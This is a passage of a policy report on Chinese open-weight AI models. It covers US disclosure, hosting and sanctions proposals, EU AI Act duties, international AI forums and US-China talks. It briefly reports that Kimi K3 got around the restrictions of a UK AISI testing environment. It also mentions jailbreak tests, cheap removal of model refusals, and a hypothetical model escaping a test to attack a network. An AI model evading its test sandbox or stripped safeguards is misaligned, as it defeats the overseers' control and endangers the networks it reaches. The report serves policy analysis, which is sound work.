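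Disclosure would help most after someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model, when every company that depends on the model needs to find out quickly. It wouldn't reduce misuse, and many customers would probably ignore the label and choose based on price. It also relies on each successive company that adapts a model to pass on accurate information, which a small developer abroad may not do.

The committees compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Their own evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. But it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately, whereas removing telecoms equipment means physically replacing radios on masts.

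### Duties on hosts and model libraries

Hosting companies offer better leverage over misuse, because the most capable open models are too large for most people to run themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, about 44 times the capacity of a 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card. A typical user therefore has to rent access, and many of the companies that rent it out are American.

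Fedasiuk proposes requiring models offered through American cloud providers to meet minimum scores on standard safety tests, such as CAISI's jailbreak tests. The Commerce Department could perhaps impose this requirement with the powers it has already used against Chinese technology in connected cars. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered a different rule that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

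The effect of a minimum score would depend heavily on what was tested. GLM-5.2 resisted most public jailbreaks in CAISI's tests but never refused to build an exploit when the request didn't mention a bad purpose, so it might pass a test that used only openly malicious requests. A regulator would also do better to test the service customers get than the bare model, because a host could then pass by adding filters and monitoring. Liability might also push hosts to add these safeguards, but a host that couldn't estimate the cost of a breach might drop Chinese models instead.

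Some users would escape these duties by using hosts in other countries, running smaller models at home, or renting bare servers and installing a model themselves. A company that rents out bare servers may not know what its customers run on them.

In April 2025 the security company Protect AI found about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on the model library Hugging Face. Fedasiuk suggests that the Commerce Department could treat such libraries as part of the technology supply chain and require them to document where their models come from and scan the models for known signs of tampering. Scanning can find malicious code hidden in a file, but a permissive model contains no such code, so its file looks the same as any other.

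The government could also require libraries to remove model versions that have been altered to strip out refusals. This would probably deter casual users, but it wouldn't stop anyone with moderate skill and money. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and dozens of mirror sites offer popular models.

American courts might block some of these rules. They have not settled whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech, however that question is resolved. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open models. Rules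 about commercial hosting services may be easier to defend than rules about publishing model weights.

### Penalties on Chinese developers

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American companies can't export controlled technology without a licence. A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy chips and software, but it doesn't by itself forbid Americans to download what the developer gives away. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, under its Chinese name Zhipu. Z.ai went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face, an American company, openly used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. This suggests that Axios is wrong to describe listing as a way of cutting off American access to a company's models.

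Treasury sanctions could go further and bar Americans from doing business with a company. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that copied American models. No listing on those grounds had followed by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Sanctions work mainly by cutting off money, but Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. The main American sanctions law also exempts "information or informational materials", and a court might decide that free weights qualify.

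Most of the recent pressure concerns distillation. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), urges American developers to take three steps:

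- Watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum use.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copies are less useful.
- Share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because copiers spread their requests across many accounts.

These steps could make copying harder. Zhou reports that Anthropic went further in October, adding a feature that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. But copiers already use resellers that hide the customer's identity, and they switch routes automatically when a developer blocks one. Altering answers also carries a risk, because an honest researcher whom a developer wrongly suspects gets worse answers and never learns why.

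A government that wants to punish distillation needs better evidence than the advisory makes public. The three agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. They also list Moonshot's use of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published under a licence that permits almost any use. These may be mistakes in an otherwise sound case, but a company could use them to contest a penalty.

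Even a fully effective policy on distillation would mostly protect American companies' investment. It might lengthen the capability lag, which would help defenders. It would not make Chinese models refuse harmful requests more often, and a developer that did all its own training could still publish a permissive model.

Chip controls act earlier, by limiting the computing power available to developers for training. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after weights become public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, since attackers need them to run large models and developers need them to build new ones. So far, though, Chinese developers have stayed only months behind American developers with about a seventh of America's computing power. The controls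 may also have encouraged companies to release models openly because they lacked the chips to serve all their customers.

### Paying for an American alternative

The House committees' first group of recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". The committees found that no American open model matched the combination of price, performance and flexibility that draws businesses to Chinese ones. In its summary of the inquiry, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

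A good American open model would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, including in countries where American rules don't apply. Fedasiuk bases this argument on the experience with Huawei, when security warnings did little to persuade countries that could not afford the alternatives. Disclosure and procurement rules would also cost companies less if they could switch to such a model.

But the subsidy would change where open models come from without making their safeguards any harder to remove than those of gpt-oss. If it produced an American open model close to the frontier, it would shorten the lag between open models and the frontier and give attackers a better tool, unless the government attached conditions. For instance, the government could require the developer to test a version fine-tuned for malicious tasks and to remove dangerous biology from the training data.

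The US government has also considered the opposite policy, restricting American developers' open-weight releases. Just Security published a criticism of the proposal in August. The restrictions would leave companies that want an open model with even fewer alternatives to Chinese ones.

### How European law treats a foreign open model

The European Union's AI Act already applies to Chinese developers. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading a model to a public repository for download as placing it on the market. Z.ai therefore has duties under the Act when Europeans can download GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, even if the company has no office in Europe.

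Those duties depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities are strong enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
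| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

Exempting open-source models from documentation requirements makes sense because outsiders can examine a published model. Examining a model doesn't make it less dangerous, so the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The legislators also noted in the Act's preamble that compliance may be harder to ensure after a developer releases an open model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which will often be before training ends.

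A model that anyone can download doesn't qualify for the exemption unless its licence also lets people use, change and share it freely. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with such a licence doesn't count as open-source.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A common estimate of the calculations in the main stage of training is:

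training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In many large models, they are a small fraction of the total. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A model with twice the active parameters and twice the text would exceed it. The largest Chinese models of 2026 may well exceed it too, but their developers don't always publish enough to check.

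Compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger, since developers now make large gains from better post-training and distillation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its abilities or how many businesses use it. It would probably need this power for a small model that was unusually good at hacking.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a standard way to show they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a safety framework, define in advance the levels of risk they won't accept, assess each model before release, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send the results to the Commission's AI Office. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek chose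 almost the same four for its policy of December 2026 and, like the Commission, calls them "systemic" risks. It may have been preparing for European law, though it could also have taken the categories from Chinese safety researchers who had read the code.

No Chinese company was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025, and none seems to have joined since. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to prove that it does.

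The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules only since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has apparently not taken public action against a Chinese developer. The best-known European action so far came under data protection law, when Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' personal data. That order affected DeepSeek's app, but Italians could still download the weights.

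A fine would worry Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, much more than a start-up with no European customers. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which would bind companies that offer it in Europe but would not remove existing copies. Some developers avoid the rules by excluding Europe in their licences, as Tencent has done with several of its Hunyuan models. If a European company then builds such a model into a product, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties. This gives law-abiding companies a good reason to choose another model, but the licence will not deter anyone planning an attack.

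### The case against restrictions, and the replies

Nobody can recall published weights, so critics argue that restrictions come too late. They are right about Kimi K3.1 Pro and every earlier model. Their argument is weaker for future models, at least in cybersecurity, where an old model becomes less useful to attackers as companies repair the flaws it can find. A rule that affected only the next generation would still be worth having. The objection is stronger in biology, because the human body's weaknesses can't be repaired the way software flaws can.

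A related objection is that criminals ignore bans, so bans hurt only honest users. Ion Stoica told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere. MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun control, but that laws still reduce harm by making forbidden things harder to get. He points out that most people get model weights from a library or a cloud provider, and that American law can reach those companies.

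The comparison with guns is imperfect because copying a file is almost free. MacCarthy's argument about hosts is stronger. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, and a legal duty to monitor customers might have led that reseller to catch the attack, but the reseller may well have been outside the reach of American and European law. MacCarthy accepts that offshore services are the real gap, and he wants to make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would also give China a reason to cooperate.

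A broad ban would immediately harm users. A start-up such as Lindy would lose the savings from switching to DeepSeek, and Hugging Face would have had no capable model to read the malicious code on its servers. Uren opposes an outright ban for these reasons. Fedasiuk, who considers Chinese models a serious threat, also opposes one, because it would be unenforceable and would cover thousands of adapted models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services. Narrower measures avoid most of this harm by, for example, letting a restaurant's chatbot keep running on Qwen while a power company uses another model.

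Many people also suspect that the warnings are protectionist. American companies lose business to free models and would gain from a ban. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic employees produced one of the most alarming reports on GLM-5.3, and the House committees relied on it. The committees also mix the danger of misuse with complaints about price competition, which mainly threatens American companies' profits.

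This warning can be true even if companies profit from it, and independent evidence supports it. UK AISI, which has no model to sell, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. The companies' staff also sometimes take positions that don't help their employers. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, which undercuts the argument for punishing Moonshot.

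The suspicion is more justified about remedies than about risks. A minimum safety score for every hosted model would apply to Grok as much as to GLM, and some American models might fail it. A ban on Chinese models alone would leave a permissive American model on sale. The minimum score is therefore better suited to reducing misuse. A rule based on origin makes more sense against backdoors and data leaks to Beijing, because the concern there is the developer's government.

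### Defences that work against any model

Every restriction above leaves some attackers with a capable model, so governments also need measures that work whichever model an attacker has. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. This includes installing updates quickly, requiring more than a password to log in, and watching networks around the clock. Governments can require these practices of banks and power companies and pay for them in hospitals and small towns.

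AI is increasing the amount of repair work. In July the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren thinks AI tools probably found many of them. Attackers can learn from a repair where to look, and use that knowledge until people install it. A small hospital can't review hundreds of updates a week, so it needs software that updates itself. It also needs to isolate old equipment that can't be updated.

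Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak use the capability lag to find flaws in widely used software, by giving security firms and researchers early access to advanced models. This helps everyone who uses the repaired software, including people in countries with no advanced AI companies. But someone with access to the models also has to look for flaws in a European company's own systems. Conner notes that the American framework may prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. To prepare during the lag, Europe needs a firm promise of access from Washington or the American companies, or a frontier model of its own.

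The purchase of DNA is the most promising place to intervene against biological weapons. Laboratories often order DNA from companies that build genetic sequences to specification. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If the company refuses the order, a chatbot's instructions are much less useful to the customer.

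Screening has gaps because it has long been mostly voluntary. A buyer can choose a company that doesn't screen, split a sequence among several suppliers or make short pieces of DNA on a benchtop machine. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. The software's makers then updated it to catch most of the redesigned versions. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected two measures, mandatory screening and protection of the models themselves, to remove most of the added risk. Of the two, only screening still works fully once a model's weights are public.

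## International agreements and talks so far

Governments have discussed AI safety in several international forums since 2023, but by early December 2026 none of these forums had produced a common rule on which models a developer may publish. A government can screen DNA orders and protect its hospitals on its own, but to keep a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous model, it needs help from the government that regulates that developer.

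| Forum | Who belongs | Main promise | Rule on open-weight release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023, more than 80 countries in 2026 | Cooperation on AI's risks, later mostly on access to AI | None | No |
| Seoul company commitments | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Publish a safety framework and withhold models that are too risky | None specific to open weights | No |
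| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Shared methods for testing models | None | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | Yearly reports and meetings | None | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries, led by China | Cooperation and training | None announced | A treaty, but no announced duties for developers |
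| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Exchange views and report serious incidents | None | No |

### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and India were among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to cooperate but accepted no specific duties. On the second day, a smaller group without China talked to leading companies about letting governments test models before release.

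The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a rule on releasing models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. One example was a model that would meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The ministers planned to have proposals ready for the following summit. China took part but did not sign the agreement.

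The next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025, focused largely on investment, jobs and access and produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the statement offered too little on national security and practical governance.

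By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the main subject had become how to spread the benefits of AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on sharing AI resources and skills. Several leading companies promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Neither promise would affect a decision to publish a model's weights. The summits after Seoul seem to have gained signatories partly by not addressing which models are too dangerous.

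### What companies promised in Seoul and what they did

Companies made more specific promises in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. The promises cover both open and closed models, but nobody has the power to enforce them.

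Z.ai signed at the summit, and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. In December 2024 a Chinese industry association secured separate voluntary safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Nine were American, and the others were Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The list did not include Mistral or any of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai still had no published framework for GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek has probably come closest to meeting the Seoul commitments with its December 2026 policy, although it never signed them.

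Companies that published frameworks have not always kept to the spirit of the commitments. Meta didn't publicly assess its most advanced open models against its framework, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to build a model whose risks it can't contain. The commitments made it normal for a large Western developer to have a written policy, but they had much less effect on the companies whose open models worry American officials.

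### Government institutes and the shared scientific report

Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models soon after the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes started with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, the first of which used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has no power over companies, so it can't stop them from publishing a model even if all its members find it dangerous.

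China does not belong to the network. Its nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted around the time of the Paris summit. The association is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and other organisations, including Concordia AI, so it is unclear whether it could make promises on the government's behalf.

China's absence is awkward because British and American testers now spend much of their time on Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a UK AISI testing environment. Chinese regulators, who also worry about loss of control, would presumably want to learn of such a result quickly. If China joined the network, Chinese testers could try to reproduce the result and ask Moonshot about it directly.

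Chinese experts take part in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, including China, have nominated advisers. The 2026 edition concluded that open-weight models have large benefits for research and for people with fewer resources. It also acknowledged the risks that a release cannot be reversed and that safeguards can be removed.

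Scientists from both countries have already helped produce a shared description of the problem. The report's purpose is to summarise evidence, so it does not recommend a policy. Time reported that the United States backed the first full edition in 2025 but not the second.

### The United Nations

The UN is the only one of these forums where every country has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, and scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

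Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The General Assembly included open models in the dialogue's list of subjects, but as something for countries to develop, along with open-source software and open data. A government could still use the dialogue to raise the risks of publishing model weights, but the meetings end in a summary by the chairs, so the most it could expect is for the summary to record its concern.

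The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American officials called the panel an overreach. It can still publish findings about American models, but it may have trouble getting information that the companies don't make public.

### China's proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed a different approach, governing AI partly by sharing it. Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 China followed with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which supports the UN bodies and calls for cross-border open-source communities. China also proposed safety guidelines for those communities, a system for testing AI risks, and different treatment for different levels of risk. These ideas could become conditions for publishing weights,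 but the plan doesn't specify any.

The plan also included a new international body, and in July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is legally independent and based in Shanghai. Its members commit to upholding the purposes of the UN Charter and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system, and lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders.

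UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Shanghai the next day, he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution in shaping AI. Both men were guests at a Chinese state event and Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, so this warm reception is weak evidence of what governments that stayed away think.

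Membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has since grown. At a Chinese foreign ministry briefing in November, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it had 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). China's legislature had just ratified the agreement, and Guo presented China as taking the lead in ratifying it, so WAICO was probably not yet doing much. Guo expected it to focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in developing countries.

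Singapore was considering an invitation to join a "China-led AI bloc", presumably WAICO, according to a Straits Times headline in September. It already belongs to the network of government institutes, so if it joined the bloc it could carry testing methods between the two groups. The Trump administration had already told US officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies in its AI Action Plan, published three days before China's in 2025.

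WAICO has an advantage over the other forums because its host government regulates the companies behind the best-known open models. If the Chinese government wanted an international standard for releasing weights, it could propose one there and require DeepSeek and Moonshot to follow it. But the United States is not a member, so the standard would not cover Meta, Nvidia or OpenAI. Many governments would also suspect that China had written it to suit its own companies.

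### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, and each issued its own account afterwards. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table", without any concrete agreement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official AI dialogue then lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents with advanced AI.

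Trump and Xi agreed to restart their governments' dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said in general terms that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific that month, describing the aim as stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). His description is the clearest sign that misuse by criminals and terrorists was on the American agenda from the start. China wanted technical talks instead of political ones, and the meetings began about four months after Trump and Xi met.

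*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes some of the American plans, citing people briefed on them. Washington hoped to work with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also wanted to raise distillation, and worried that a future Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. Such a model would probably have open weights, so this worry also involved open-weight models, even if nobody listed them as a separate topic.

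Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. The official Chinese description was that the two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

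Trump and Xi then met in Washington. As the summit ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Within hours, the two governments announced more modest results in separate statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both statements describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026".

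The US and Chinese governments have used different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI throughout the quoted passage. Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions open weights, criminals or terrorists.

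### What the incident channel could do about open models

Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. The statements also don't define a serious incident.

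Such a channel is best suited to accidents at a company that can see what its model is doing. If a closed American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network, OpenAI or Anthropic could find the activity in its records, and the US government could tell the Chinese government that the attack was not deliberate. Researchers at the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing argue for this kind of communication because a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

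Criminals who use downloaded models are harder to deal with, because China can't warn anyone about an attack that neither it nor the developer can see. After the attacks on South Korean banks, Washington could have used such a channel to send CrowdStrike's findings to Beijing, which might have helped identify the attacker or a reseller in China. That would have been useful, but only after the damage was done, and South Korea, the victim, is not part of the channel.

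### The Shenzhen meeting

The plans for November went a little further. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Although each country could ignore what it learned, this exchange would be the part of the dialogue most relevant to open weights, because developers cannot recall them after release.

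Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention open models, AI testing or a session of the new dialogue. Xi also praised their cooperation against drugs and online fraud, but he treated crime and AI as separate subjects. Investigators who already work together on fraud might still be able to pursue criminals who use AI without waiting for an agreement about models.

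Bessent gave the American account on television the next day. He said both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The Chinese account contains only the general phrase about human control.

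In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks "dangerous", but the remedy he offered was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not claim to have asked Xi to restrict them. Preventing misuse by non-state actors was an American aim in May, and cyberattacks were on the draft agenda in September. Before the two presidents met in Washington, Hall had described open models as a problem confronting them. However, no official statement from either side records an agreement about criminals, terrorists or open weights.

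### What countries that use other countries' models ask for

Most governments do not regulate any developer near the frontier. Their companies and universities use models from the United States and China, and the governments mainly ask for more access. More than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI skills and infrastructure, which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024. In Shanghai two years later, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The New Delhi declaration also responded to the demand for access.

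Open weights already meet part of this demand, since a university in Ethiopia can download a Chinese model without asking permission. Access to closed models is less reliable. When the United States applied export controls to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, foreign users lost access to them for weeks. Foreign governments therefore have a good reason to resist any rule that would make the strongest models available only in closed form, even if they accept that some open models are dangerous.

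These governments also want a say in the rules. Guterres made their case in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". This is a fair objection to the US-China dialogue, where two governments discuss models used worldwide. It is weaker against a release rule itself, because countries with little money for security stand to lose most when criminals get a better hacking tool.

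South Korean developers rely heavily on Chinese models, and an attacker used Chinese models against the country's banks. South Korea would gain from safer open models but lose from a ban on them, so it would probably want release conditions that affect only the few most capable models. No forum has yet put such a proposal to it.

### Why no forum has produced a common release rule

American officials object in principle to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In September 2026 the United States urged the G20, the group of large economies, to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. The administration argues that rules would slow American companies and that their lead is the best defence against dangerous foreign models.

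A lead gives defenders time, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down in return, and negotiations would have to test that assumption.

Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic, in a headline that The Straits Times carried. According to Asia Times (2026), other Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, especially after China recruited 28 partners for its new organisation. They expected further American controls whatever the talks achieved. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

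From Beijing's point of view, a limit on open weights would require China to give up something that wins it users and goodwill, while the United States kept its closed models and its chip controls. That is a reasonable complaint about a one-sided deal, but it does not show that open release is safe.

Governments other than those of the United States and China tend to say that talks have failed because too few countries are represented. They want decisions made at the UN or in new bodies where they have seats. Including more countries would make a rule more legitimate but probably not easier to agree on, since the UN has the widest membership of any forum and is the least likely to bind the United States.

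The way the talks are organised has also made agreement less likely. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models often aren't the officials with the authority to regulate them. For example, CAISI can measure how easily someone can jailbreak GLM-5.2, but the Treasury secretary leads the American side of the dialogue.

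Fudan University researchers in Shanghai note that trade negotiators have taken over from the diplomats and science officials who ran the 2024 talks. They see practical reasons for the change, since the trade teams meet often and know each other. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions. If one side treats limits on open models as a concession, it will want something in return. China most obviously wants chips, which Washington kept out of the September proposal.

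The most basic obstacle is probably that neither the American nor the Chinese government has decided what it wants done about open weights. Negotiators can't agree on a threshold that their own governments haven't set. The American review framework reportedly exempts open models, and Trump's AI Action Plan encourages American companies to publish them. Webster found that the Chinese government is just as undecided.

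Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). George Chen, a consultant, told Ng he expects both sides to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, where they can show results and build trust before taking on AI.

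## What a shared safety standard would require and how it could be checked

A common release rule would need at least six parts: a list of dangerous abilities, a threshold for each, a common test, a decision about what developers may do with models above the threshold, a way to report incidents, and consequences for a breach. Companies and researchers have published proposals for most of these. The proposals tend to cover testing in detail but give much less detail on what should happen when a developer ignores the result.

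### Which abilities to cover

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would need to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too.

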